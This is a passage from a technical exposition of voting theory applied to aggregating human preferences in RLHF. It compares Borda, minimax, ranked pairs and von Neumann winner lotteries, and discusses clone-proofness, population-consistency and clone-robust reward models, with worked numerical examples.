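Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the use of such signs. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Borda violates this condition, as green's effect on the other two colours shows. Maskin considers the condition too strict because it prevents a rule from considering strength of preference. His weaker version also lets the group's ranking depend on how many options each person places between the two. Green may then affect the choice between red and blue, because two people place green between those colours. Maskin proved that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this weaker condition and several others that nearly all voting rules meet. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda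 rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to a finite number of voters.

The number of options ranked between two others can measure strength of preference, but that depends on who made the list. In an election with a few well-known candidates, it may reflect how strongly the voters feel. The responses in a training set usually come from a language model, so the number that fall between two answers partly reflects what the model tends to write. Adding several near-copies of green would widen the gap between red and blue even if nobody's feelings changed.

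Some theoretical work also directly supports RLHF as a way of serving the average user. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, even when users disagree, provided the training responses come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF.

The usual objection to broad acceptability is that it rewards blandness. An answer that nobody minds can outscore a distinctive one that many people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can leave a majority dissatisfied when it dilutes a style or value that a large group strongly prefers, and can smooth away rare but important preferences.

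### Dropping the weakest defeat

Several rules choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and use the size of the majorities only to resolve cycles. The simplest is minimax, which picks the option whose largest margin of defeat is smallest. In the running example, A's only loss is to C, by 0.10, while B loses to A by 0.20 and C loses to B by 0.40, so minimax picks A. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so minimax always selects it.

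Minimax can choose an option that loses to every other one, which is a serious flaw. Suppose 99 annotators divide equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Of these annotators, 48 rank a fourth option, D, first, and the other 51 rank it last. D loses to each of the others by 51 to 48, but A, B and C each lose one contest by 66 to 33. Minimax picks D because its worst defeat is the narrowest.

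Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, avoids this. *The River Method* (2025) describes the procedure as building a diagram of arrows, each pointing from the winner of a contest to the loser. The procedure adds the arrows one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and leaves out any that would complete a cycle. The option with no arrow pointing to it wins. In the running example, the procedure first adds B over C, with a margin of 0.40, and then A over B, with 0.20. It leaves out C over A, with 0.10, because that arrow would complete the cycle. This gives the ranking A, B, C.

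This procedure always chooses from the Smith set. Every member of the set beats every option outside it, so no chain of majorities leads from an outsider to a member. An arrow from a member to an outsider therefore cannot complete a cycle, and the procedure always adds it. Every outsider then has an arrow pointing to it and cannot win. In the example with 99 annotators, ranked pairs needs a tie-break to choose among A, B and C, but it cannot choose D.

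Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, justify discounting the weakest majority in a cycle. They treat a cycle as evidence that the majorities are incoherent, and this incoherence raises the margin an option needs to defeat another without making defeat impossible. Under their rule, Split Cycle, a majority counts as a defeat unless it is the weakest in some cycle. In the running example, C's win over A is the weakest, so it does not count, and A is the only undefeated option. With more options, Split Cycle can leave several undefeated. Ranked Pairs and Beat Path (also known as the Schulze method) always pick one of them.

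Beat Path compares chains of majorities, measuring each chain's strength by its smallest margin. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 0.20 and C's direct win over A has a strength of 0.10, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, by 0.20 to 0.10, because the chain from B to A includes C's win over A.

These rules are easiest to justify when the votes are a sample from a larger population. The narrowest majority in a cycle is then the most likely to be a sampling error, provided each pair has a similar number of votes. C's 55 to 45 win over A could easily have arisen by chance. But if the 100 annotators are the whole group, these rules override the 55 who prefer C to A only because the other two majorities are larger.

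A few votes can also change the winner. Suppose three of the 45 annotators who rank A > B > C switch to B > C > A. A's win over B shrinks to 57 to 43, and C's win over A grows to 58 to 42. A's win over B is now the narrowest of the three, so minimax and ranked pairs both switch from A to B. Borda switches from B to A if, instead, two of the 25 annotators who rank B > C > A change to A > B > C, which puts A ahead of B by 109 points to 108.

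### Why a symmetric cycle has no best single option

Discounting the weakest majority works only if one majority is weaker than the rest. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people in which all the majorities are equal.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | Red > Blue > Green |
| Bob | Green > Red > Blue |
| Carla | Blue > Green > Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 2 to 1. Each colour has one win, three Borda points and one 2-to-1 defeat, so Copeland, Borda and minimax all return a three-way tie. Ranked pairs needs a tie-break to determine which majority to leave out.

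No rule that treats people equally and colours equally can do better. If we rename red as blue, blue as green and green as red, Ana's ranking becomes Carla's, Carla's becomes Bob's and Bob's becomes Ana's, so the group still has the same three rankings. A rule that picked red from the original votes would have to pick blue after the renaming, but it would also have to pick red because the rankings are the same. Any single choice must therefore depend on something other than the preferences, such as alphabetical order or the toss of a coin.

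In RLHF, the randomness of training may decide which colour wins. A Bradley-Terry fit to these preferences should give the three colours the same score, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that in practice one is likely to end up slightly ahead. With a weak KL penalty, the language model could give that colour almost every time, even though two of the three people prefer the same other colour to it. A strong penalty would keep the model close to its reference distribution, which need not reflect these people's preferences either. The only lottery that stays the same under the renaming gives each colour a probability of one third.

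## Computing a von Neumann winner

For a perfectly balanced cycle of three colours, symmetry alone fixes the lottery at one third each. When the majorities differ in size, finding the lottery takes a calculation. A von Neumann winner is a lottery p that satisfies

Σ p(a) M(a,b) ≥ 0 for every option b,

where the sum runs over all options a. In matrix notation this is pᵀM ≥ 0, with one inequality for each column of the margin matrix. The total for column b is the lottery's expected margin against b, so a total of zero or more means that the lottery wins at least half the time against b. It then also wins at least half the time against any other lottery, because its margin against a lottery is a weighted average of the column totals.

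### Why one always exists

Applied to expected margins, von Neumann's minimax theorem states:

max_p min_q pᵀMq = min_q max_p pᵀMq.

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt, 2022) gives a short proof that this common value, v, is zero when M is skew-symmetric.

1. Exchanging the two players reverses the margin, so pᵀMq = −qᵀMp.
2. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore min_q max_p (−qᵀMp), which equals −max_q min_p qᵀMp.
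3. Apart from the names of the two lotteries, max_q min_p qᵀMp is the same as the left-hand side, so it equals v.
4. Hence v = −v, and v must be zero.

Some lottery, called a von Neumann winner, therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every single option and every other lottery.

Skew-symmetry also implies that a von Neumann winner ties with every option in its support, so it gives no probability to any option it beats. The margin of any lottery p against itself, pᵀMp, is zero. This margin is also the average of the column totals, weighted by p. For a von Neumann winner, none of the totals is negative, so the average can be zero only if every option with positive probability has a column total of zero.

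### The linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the n probabilities and the guaranteed margin v:

- maximise v
- subject to Σ p(a) M(a,b) ≥ v for every option b
- with Σ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0 for every option a.

Standard software solves this in time that grows polynomially with the number of options. The best v is always zero, so if the software returns a value that differs from zero by more than rounding error, the matrix contains a mistake, such as an entry that is not the negative of its mirror image. Anyone can verify a lottery, however it was produced, by multiplying it into the matrix and checking that no total is negative.

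With v set to zero, the running example has three inequalities, one for each opponent:

- against A: −0.20 p(B) + 0.10 p(C) ≥ 0
- against B: 0.20 p(A) − 0.40 p(C) ≥ 0
- against C: −0.10 p(A) + 0.40 p(B) ≥ 0

These conditions require p(C) ≥ 2p(B), p(A) ≥ 2p(C) and 4p(B) ≥ p(A), which combine to give p(A) ≥ 2p(C) ≥ 4p(B) ≥ p(A). Because this chain begins and ends with p(A), all its terms must be equal. The probabilities add up to one, so A has probability 4/7, B has 1/7 and C has 2/7.

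In practice the matrix is an estimate. If no entry is wrong by more than δ, the lottery computed from it has a true margin of at least −δ against every option, and so wins at least (1 − δ)/2 of the time. Dudík and colleagues call a lottery with such a guarantee an approximate von Neumann winner. They also apply the definition to policies, by giving each policy its own row and column in the matrix. There are usually far too many policies to write this matrix out, so they developed algorithms that approximate the lottery without doing so.

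### The formula for three options

The same reasoning gives a formula for any cycle of three. Suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. The inequalities become c·p(C) ≥ a·p(B), a·p(A) ≥ b·p(C) and b·p(B) ≥ c·p(A). They again form a closed chain, so all three are equalities, and the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio b : c : a. The running example has a = 0.20, b = 0.40 and c = 0.10, which gives 4 : 1 : 2, as before. In the table, we check the result by adding each option's contributions to the lottery's margin against each opponent.

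| Opponent | From A (4/7) | From B (1/7) | From C (2/7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2/7 | +0.2/7 | 0 |
| B | +0.8/7 | 0 | −0.8/7 | 0 |
| C | −0.4/7 | +0.4/7 | 0 | 0 |

Each option's share is proportional to the margin of the one contest it is not in. This follows because the lottery must tie with every option. For it to tie with A, A's wins against B must cancel its losses to C, which means a·p(B) = c·p(C). A's own share does not appear because A always ties with itself. A's margins therefore fix only the ratio of B's share to C's, and the margin between B and C helps to fix A's share.

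Treating the lottery as a strategy also helps explain why B, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share in the running example. B is an attractive choice because it beats C heavily, and the best reply to B is A. The larger B's win over C, the more often a player needs to name A to keep an opponent from gaining by naming B. B's 70 to 30 win over C gives it the lead in Borda points, but in the lottery that win adds to A's share. B's share depends on the contest between A and C, which is the closest of the three. A Borda winner does not always get the smallest share. With margins of a = 0.20, b = 0.30 and c = 0.25, B is still the Borda winner, but its share is larger than C's.

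B can lose probability by gaining votes, which is hard to defend in itself. If B's win over C grew to 80 to 20 and nothing else changed, the ratio would become 6 : 1 : 2, and B's share would fall from 14 to 11 percent. C's share would fall in the same proportion, and A's would rise.

### Which options receive probability

A von Neumann winner never gives probability to an option outside the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat every outsider. If a lottery gave probability to options both inside and outside the set, an opponent could keep only the inside options and scale up their probabilities proportionally to sum to one. Against that opponent, the original lottery would tie on average when it drew an insider and lose when it drew an outsider, so it would lose overall and could not be a von Neumann winner. If a lottery gave probability only to outsiders, any member of the set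 would beat it.

A Condorcet winner is the only member of the Smith set, so it receives all the probability. This is true even if the options below it form a cycle, as in the earlier table of four responses from Liu and colleagues.

The lottery can also exclude members of the Smith set. In the earlier example with options W, X, Y and Z, the von Neumann winner gives one third each to W, X and Y, and nothing to Z, which every voter ranks below Y. If every voter ranks one option below another, the lower one gets no probability. Moving its probability to the better option would not lower any column total and would raise the better option's own total above zero. The new lottery would be a von Neumann winner that beats an option in its own support, which is impossible.

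Liu and colleagues proved that, if no two options tie, a von Neumann winner puts all its probability on one option if and only if that option is a Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, it mixes at least three options. A mix of only two can't be a von Neumann winner, because the stronger option ties with itself and beats the other, so it beats the lottery.

### Uniqueness and ties

There is usually only one von Neumann winner. If the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two options, the von Neumann winner is unique and its support contains an odd number of options. This is a 1997 theorem of Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton, cited in Brandl, Brandt and Stricker's *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (2018).

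The proof depends on parity. If we count margins in votes, every margin between two different options is then an odd number. The lottery ties with each option in its support, so its probabilities solve a set of equations, one for each of those options, with every total equal to zero. If the support has an even number of options, the table of margins between them has an odd determinant, which can't be zero. The only solution then sets every probability to zero, so the support can't be even. If the support is odd, deleting one option leaves an even table, which implies that the equations fix the probabilities up to a common factor. Now suppose there were two different von Neumann winners. A coin flip between them would also be a von Neumann winner, and both originals would have to tie with every option in its support. Both would therefore solve the equations for that support, which is impossible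 because those equations have only one solution whose probabilities sum to one.

The solution is usually unique even when the number of voters is even, as in the running example with 100 annotators. Brandt notes that the matrices with several solutions have measure zero, so a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a unique solution with probability one. But exact ties are common when each pair receives only a few votes.

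Suppose five of the 25 annotators who rank B > C > A swap their last two places. A and C then tie 50 to 50, and any lottery over A and C that gives A a probability of at least two thirds is a von Neumann winner. The solutions always form a connected range, since any mixture of two von Neumann winners is also a von Neumann winner. Software will return one of them, often at an end of the range, so a developer who wants reproducible results needs a rule for choosing, such as taking the most evenly spread lottery.

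The lottery can also jump when a contest passes through a tie. If only four annotators swap, C still beats A by 51 to 49, and the lottery gives A 65 percent, B 3 percent and C 32 percent. If six swap, A becomes the Condorcet winner and gets 100 percent. The jump matters less than its size suggests, because someone who kept using the four-swap lottery after six swaps would still win 49.4 percent of the time against A.

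Away from ties, the probabilities change gradually as rankings change, which is an advantage over rules that pick a single option. In the previous section, minimax and ranked pairs switched from A to B when three of the 45 annotators who rank A > B > C changed to B > C > A. The same change leaves A's probability at 57 percent, raises B's from 14 to 23 percent and lowers C's from 29 to 20 percent.

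### Counting only who wins

Another version of the lottery ignores the size of each majority. It replaces every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1, then solves the same game. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied this version in 1993 and called its support the bipartisan set, a name that the economist Roger Myerson suggested. The name refers to two parties that each choose a platform and care only about winning the election.

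In the version that uses margins, a randomly chosen member of the population decides each contest between two options, whereas in the version that counts only which option wins, a majority vote of the whole population decides. Margins are therefore the right input for someone who wants to please a randomly chosen user as often as possible.

In a cycle of three, counting only wins gives each option a probability of one third, whatever the margins. In the running example, that lottery would win only 46.7 percent of the time against B when a random annotator decides. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give a more extreme example with 100 voters, whose options are renamed X, Y and Z here.

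| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | Z > X > Y |
| 48 | X > Y > Z |
| 3 | Y > Z > X |

Suppose that among 100 voters, X beats Y by 97 to 3, Y beats Z by 51 to 49, and Z beats X by 52 to 48. Counting only wins gives Y a probability of one third, although 97 voters prefer X to Y. Using margins gives Z 94 percent, Y 4 percent and X 2 percent, so Y still has twice the probability of X. The result using margins is much closer to the choice of most single-winner rules, which pick Z, though Borda's rule picks X.

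Both versions belong to a family that Fishburn defined in 1984, in which an increasing function first transforms each margin. A steeper function gives more influence to large majorities. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that only the version with untransformed margins is always efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better for some voters and at least as good for the rest. They count one lottery as at least as good as another for a voter if, for every option x, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome the voter likes at least as much as x.

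Their proof that wins alone are not enough uses five voters and nine options. The majorities are so symmetric that any rule that depends only on them and treats the options equally must give each option a probability of one ninth. But on every ballot, each of three poor options is ranked directly below one of three better options, though not always the same one. Moving all the probability from the poor options to the better ones would therefore benefit all five voters.

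Such failures seem to be rare. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker did not find one in their simulations, and the two versions almost always gave positive probability to the same options. Counting only wins also has the advantage of not requiring the exact margins. The version with margins requires them only for the few options in contention, since the others receive no probability.

### How several fields found the same rule

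In his 1965 paper Kreweras, a French mathematician, considered only who wins each contest. Fishburn had the same idea independently and named it the maximal lottery. Others then rediscovered it under new names. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover called it the game theory procedure in 1992. The mathematicians David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan studied the version based on wins in the 1990s, at about the same time as Laffond and his co-authors.

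Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen proposed the version with margins as a practical voting method in 2010. They thought it was probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, and called it "simple to use in practice". In France, Rémi Peyre and Lê Nguyên Hoang promoted the version based on wins as the *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, or randomised Condorcet vote.

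Most earlier algorithms for learning from comparisons assumed a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues turned to the von Neumann winner because it exists without that assumption. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues used the same equilibrium to rate game-playing programs and called the method Nash averaging.

These repeated discoveries are some evidence that the definition is natural, but they do not show that it is the best target. Most of the researchers started with a table of pairwise contests and wanted to extend the Condorcet winner, and a zero-sum game is the obvious tool for that. Separate work on what a voting rule should do when groups of voters merge or options have near-copies gives the lottery a more independent justification.

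### An urn that approximates the lottery

A group can also approximate the lottery without a computer or a table of margins. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt devised a procedure that uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. The starting mix of labels does not matter. Each round has four steps.

1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls at random.
2. The option that the voter prefers becomes the winner of the round.
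3. The voter relabels the other ball with the winning option and returns both balls to the urn.
4. Occasionally, with a small probability called the mutation rate, someone draws a random ball and gives it a random label.

If the mutation rate is low enough and the urn is large enough, the shares of rounds that the options win in the long run are almost certain to be close to a von Neumann winner. The mix of balls in the urn is also close to a von Neumann winner most of the time.

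This happens because an option gains balls, on average, whenever it beats the current mix. Let x(a) be the share of balls labelled a. A round pairs a with a different option b with probability about 2x(a)x(b). The number of a balls then rises by one if the voter prefers a and falls by one if the voter prefers b. Summed over all opponents, the expected change is 2x(a) times the expected margin of a against the urn's mix. At a von Neumann winner, every option in the support ties with the mix, so its expected change is zero. An option that loses to the mix tends to disappear. Mutation is necessary because without it an option could never return after losing its last ball, and the urn would eventually contain only one label.

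Brandt illustrates the process with 12 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A > B > C > D |
| 4 | C > A > B > D |
| 3 | D > B > C > A |

A beats B 9 to 3, B beats C 8 to 4, and C beats A 7 to 5. D loses to each of them 9 to 3. The three-option formula gives A one third, B one sixth and C one half. In a simulation with 50,000 balls, a mutation rate of 0.01 and ten million rounds, the options' shares of the balls approached these values.

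The procedure needs only one comparison at a time from each voter, so nobody has to reveal a full ranking, and voters can join, leave or change their minds. But its guarantee applies to the average over many rounds, not to any single round, so it suits a group that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly.

### How much the lottery leaves to chance

Apart from exact ties, the lottery leaves the decision to chance only when no option beats all the others. This partly answers the objection, which many people raise, to deciding by chance when voters have stated their preferences. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig contrast the lottery with random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. Random dictatorship still randomises when one option wins every contest, unless all voters share a favourite. In the running example, it would choose A with probability 45 percent,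 B with 25 percent and C with 30 percent.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker measured how often the lottery randomises by generating 100,000 sets of votes for each combination of several numbers of voters and options. They treated voters as interchangeable, so that a set of votes consists only of how many people submit each ranking, and made all such sets equally likely. With 501 voters, the version with margins gave these results:

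| Number of options | One option for certain | Mix of three | Mix of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

With 21 options, the lottery based on margins gave positive probability to 2.87 of them on average, compared with 3.18 for the lottery based only on wins. These counts can exaggerate the role of chance, since some options may have tiny probabilities. The simulations therefore also measured Shannon entropy, rescaled to be 0 when the lottery is certain to pick one option and 1 when all options are equally likely. By this measure, the lottery based on margins randomised considerably less than the one based on wins. The lottery in the running example scores 0.87, so a cycle of three can still leave a great deal to chance.

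Brandl, Brandt and Stricker regard their figures as upper bounds for real elections, because their model produces fewer Condorcet winners than real voters do. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig simulated 15 voters using a spatial model, in which each voter prefers options closer to their own position. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 percent of cases with three options and in 59 percent with 50. These results may not apply to language models, which can produce far more than 50 responses to a prompt. Earlier simulations with up to 30 options found an average support of fewer than four options, but it may be larger with thousands.

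Chance is easier to accept in recurring decisions, because over hundreds of draws the results come close to the lottery's probabilities. But the lottery wins at least half the time only on average across its possible picks, so a majority may still prefer another option to the one drawn. In the running example, whenever the lottery picks A, 55 of the 100 annotators prefer C.

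## What happens when options are duplicated or groups of voters are merged

The von Neumann winner depends on which options are listed and which voters are counted, and both can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. For example, a developer may sample a few more responses or combine the votes of annotators from two countries. How a rule reacts to these changes is one of the main reasons to choose it over another.

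Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, though not necessarily in the same order. A rule is clone-proof if adding or removing a clone never changes the result, except perhaps for which of the clones wins. Nicolaus Tideman, who invented ranked pairs, introduced this condition in 1987. It rules out vote-splitting, which *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) illustrates with 100 voters. If 62 of them prefer X to Y, X wins. If a clone of X joins and those 62 split 28 to 34 between X and its clone, Y wins with 38 first-place votes.

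Clones matter for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. A sample therefore contains many texts that differ only in wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer depends more on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses than on what people want. Developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The problem also arises when the options are policies, because a large class may contain many that behave identically.

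### Copies that change the winner

An exact copy is a clone that also ties with the original. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Copeland's rule gives each option one point, and then an exact copy of B is added.

| Option | Wins | Ties | Losses | Copeland points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Copy of B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

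The copy of B gives A a second win and C a second loss, so A now wins alone. Dudík and colleagues show that counting ties differently does not fix this. If a tie earns nothing, A still wins alone. If a tie earns a full point, A, B and the copy tie for first, and C loses.

The same exact copy of B changes the Borda winner in the running example from B to A. Before the copy is added, B's average win rate is 55 percent and A's is 52.5 percent. Adding the copy raises A's average to 55 percent, because A gains another opponent that it beats 60 to 40. It lowers B's average to 53.3 percent, because B only ties with its copy.

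A clone can also help the option it resembles, if voters agree on which of the two is better. In the earlier colour example, all five people rank green directly below red, so green is a clone of red. Adding green makes red the Borda winner instead of blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this by training a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With two colours on the list, standard RLHF produced a model that nearly always answered blue. With green added, the model nearly always answered red. A model trained with a game-theoretic method answered blue in both cases.

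With enough clones, almost any option can win under Borda's rule. *Obvious Independence of Clones* proves that if X beats Y by any margin, adding clones of Y can make Y win, provided at least one voter prefers Y to X. Suppose 90 of 100 voters prefer X to Y, and someone adds nine variants of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X beats ten options on each of 90 ballots, for 900 points. Y beats its nine variants on all 100 ballots and X on ten, for 910 points.

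Elo ratings have a similar weakness. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three players in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C only about 63 percent of the time, because the many close games against copies of B outweigh the one lopsided pairing.

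Minimax is not clone-proof either. In the earlier example with 99 annotators, A, B and C are clones. If only A and D are available, A wins by 51 to 48, but adding B and C makes minimax pick D. Ranked pairs, Beat Path and Split Cycle are clone-proof, though ranked pairs needs a suitable tie-breaking method. Instant-runoff voting is also clone-proof, but it can reject a Condorcet winner.

### Why the lottery only divides a share

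The von Neumann winner is clone-proof, and for exact copies the proof takes two steps.

1. B and its copy have identical rows in the margin matrix. Moving probability from one to the other therefore leaves every column total unchanged.
2. They also have identical columns, so the copy adds no new inequality for the lottery to satisfy.

A lottery on the longer list is therefore a von Neumann winner exactly when adding the two copies' probabilities gives a von Neumann winner on the original list. In the running example, A keeps 4/7 and C keeps 2/7, while B and its copy can split the remaining 1/7 in any proportion. The solution is no longer unique, but voters are indifferent among the solutions. The same argument applies to the Blackwell winner if the copy matches the original on every criterion.

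When voters do distinguish between the clones, the lottery divides the share as it would if the clones were the only options. If 60 of the 100 annotators prefer B to its clone, B keeps the whole 1/7. If three clones of B form a cycle, they divide the 1/7 according to the three-option formula.

To see why, suppose B's original share is divided among the clones in the proportions given by a von Neumann winner among the clones alone. Every other option has the same margin against each clone as it had against B, so the full lottery's total against that option does not change. Its total against any one clone is the old total against B plus B's share times the clone-only lottery's margin against that clone, and neither term is negative.

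Brandl and colleagues call this stronger property composition-consistency. Random dictatorship, which adopts a randomly chosen voter's favourite, is clone-proof but lacks it. Suppose two voters rank X > Y′ > Y, one ranks X > Y > Y′ and three rank Y > Y′ > X, so that Y and Y′ are clones. Random dictatorship chooses X and Y with probability one half each and never chooses Y′. If Y and Y′ were the only options, it would choose Y′ with probability one third, so composition-consistency requires Y′ to get a third of the clones' combined half, or one sixth.

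### Near-copies

Real paraphrases are rarely perfect clones, because some annotators will rank another response between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other and by the average number of options that voters place between them. None of the 1,070 Scottish local elections in the study contained perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. In the average election, the closest pair were ranked next to each other on about 76 percent of complete ballots.

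No reasonable rule is fully robust to near-clones. Delemazure proves this for every rule that follows the majority when there are only two options, using an example of this form:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 500 | X > Y > Z |
| 500 | Z > Y > X |
| 1 | X > Z > Y |

All but one of the 1,001 voters rank X and Y next to each other. X beats both other options by 501 to 500, so it is the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner gives it all the probability. If X were a true clone of Y, Y would win once X was removed. But when X is removed, Z wins, because it beats Y by 501 to 500. Adding voters to the two large groups can bring X and Y arbitrarily close to being perfect clones without changing this result. Halpern and colleagues likewise note that a near-clone can affect the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

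The jump in probabilities matters less than its size suggests, as is also true when a contest passes through a tie. If a new response's margins against every option are within ε of the original's, the old lottery still beats the new response at least (1 − ε)/2 of the time. In the example, someone who kept using Z after X joined the list would still beat X 49.95 percent of the time.

Large changes also require contests that are close to tied. Suppose we add a paraphrase of B to the running example. It ties with B and has the same record as B against the other answers, except that it loses to A by 59 to 41 instead of 60 to 40. The von Neumann winner then gives A 59 percent, the paraphrase 15 percent and C 26 percent. Before, it gave A 57 percent, B 14 percent and C 29 percent. B now gets nothing because the paraphrase does slightly better against A, but very little has changed for a developer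 who regards the two texts as the same answer.

Delemazure also considers a weaker condition, requiring only that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the result. With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Beat Path can all violate this condition, however close the two are to being clones. But if no contests tie and the Smith set has at most three members, as is true of most large elections, the condition holds for every single-winner rule that chooses from the Smith set and ignores options outside it. In data from Scottish elections, figure-skating judges and small groups ranking statements written by a language model, removing one of the two closest options changed the result less often the closer they were to being clones, especially under the clone-proof rules.

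### Weighting a reward model by distance

Developers who want to keep using a reward model can try to correct for near-copies when they fit it. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) represent each response as a point, with similar responses close together. They call a fitting method robust if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, is not robust.

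Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. The weighted fit then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of the two responses compared. For example, suppose the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response is added at (0.9,1), it takes most of that response's share, so the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy's is 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

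The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, a Borda score in which crowded responses count for less. In the running example, suppose B and its exact copy each have a weight of one sixth, while A and C each have a weight of one third. If we count a response against itself as a tie, B scores 53.3 percent and A scores 51.7 percent, so B regains the lead it lost when every response counted equally.

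Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if each annotator's valuation changes only gradually with distance and the data show the true win rate for every pair. The result depends on how the developer measures distance. "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" share most of their words, and a measure that placed them close together would break the assumption of gradual change. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the developer has to specify which responses count as close instead of detecting duplicates.

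Responses can also be close in voters' rankings without being similar to each other. Red and green are clones in the colour example, but all five people prefer red to green, so an accurate distance measure would keep them apart. Even if the developer gave red and green a weight of one quarter each and blue one half, red would still score 57.5 percent to blue's 55 percent. The repair deals with redundant paraphrases, but it does not make Borda's rule clone-proof or make it choose the Condorcet winner.

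The experimental evidence is a single case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". Procaccia and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance scored highest on the original data and art scored highest after near-copies were added. The weighted scores hardly changed. They present this as an illustration and note that real answers may not fall into such distinct groups. In practice each response may also appear in only one comparison, and they suggest grouping similar responses before fitting.

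### Merging groups of voters

Unlike duplicating an option, doubling the size of a group of voters should increase its influence. But it would be odd for two groups to reject together a result that each would accept separately. A rule is population-consistent if, whenever it selects the same lottery for two separate groups, it also selects that lottery for the combined group.

If two groups of voters share a von Neumann winner, that lottery is also a von Neumann winner of the merged group. The merged group's margin matrix is an average of the two groups' matrices, weighted by size, so a lottery with no negative column totals in either matrix has none in the average.

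Borda's rule is also population-consistent, since an option with the most points in each group has the most points overall. But H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can both be population-consistent and always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the running example, minimax and ranked pairs both pick A from the original 100 annotators. Suppose a second group of 42 has 22 people who rank A > C > B and 20 who rank C > B > A. A majority of this group ranks A first, so both rules pick A again. But in the combined group of 142, C beats A by 75 to 67 and B by 72 to 70. C is now the Condorcet winner, so both rules must switch to it.

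The von Neumann winner also switches. It gives A a 57 percent chance in the first group, 100 percent in the second and zero in the combined group. This does not violate population-consistency, which applies only when the two groups' lotteries agree on every probability. That will rarely happen by chance if the lottery involves several options, so the property offers less protection than its name suggests.

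Merging can also enlarge the set of acceptable lotteries. A symmetric cycle and its reverse both give each option a probability of one third. If two equally large groups with these opposite cycles merge, every contest is tied and every lottery becomes a von Neumann winner. Brandl and colleagues point out that a stricter version of population-consistency, which would forbid such additions, fails in these cases. The two versions are equivalent whenever the combined group has a unique von Neumann winner.

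The table compares the rules covered so far.

| Rule | Clone-proof | Population-consistent | Always picks a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | No |
| Borda | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax | No | No | Yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Beat Path, Split Cycle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Von Neumann winner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

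### The only rule with both properties

Brandl and colleagues proved that the von Neumann winner is the only probabilistic rule that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent, and that no deterministic rule is both. They count a rule as deterministic if it returns a set of tied options without assigning them probabilities. The theorem also requires ties to be rare. Without this requirement, a rule could satisfy both properties by returning every option that no other option beats unanimously, but it would rarely pick a single winner.

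Both properties are necessary for the result. Borda's rule and random dictatorship are population-consistent but not composition-consistent. If we cube every margin before solving the game, the resulting lottery is composition-consistent, but it is not population-consistent when there are four or more options. The proof for merged groups no longer works because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes.

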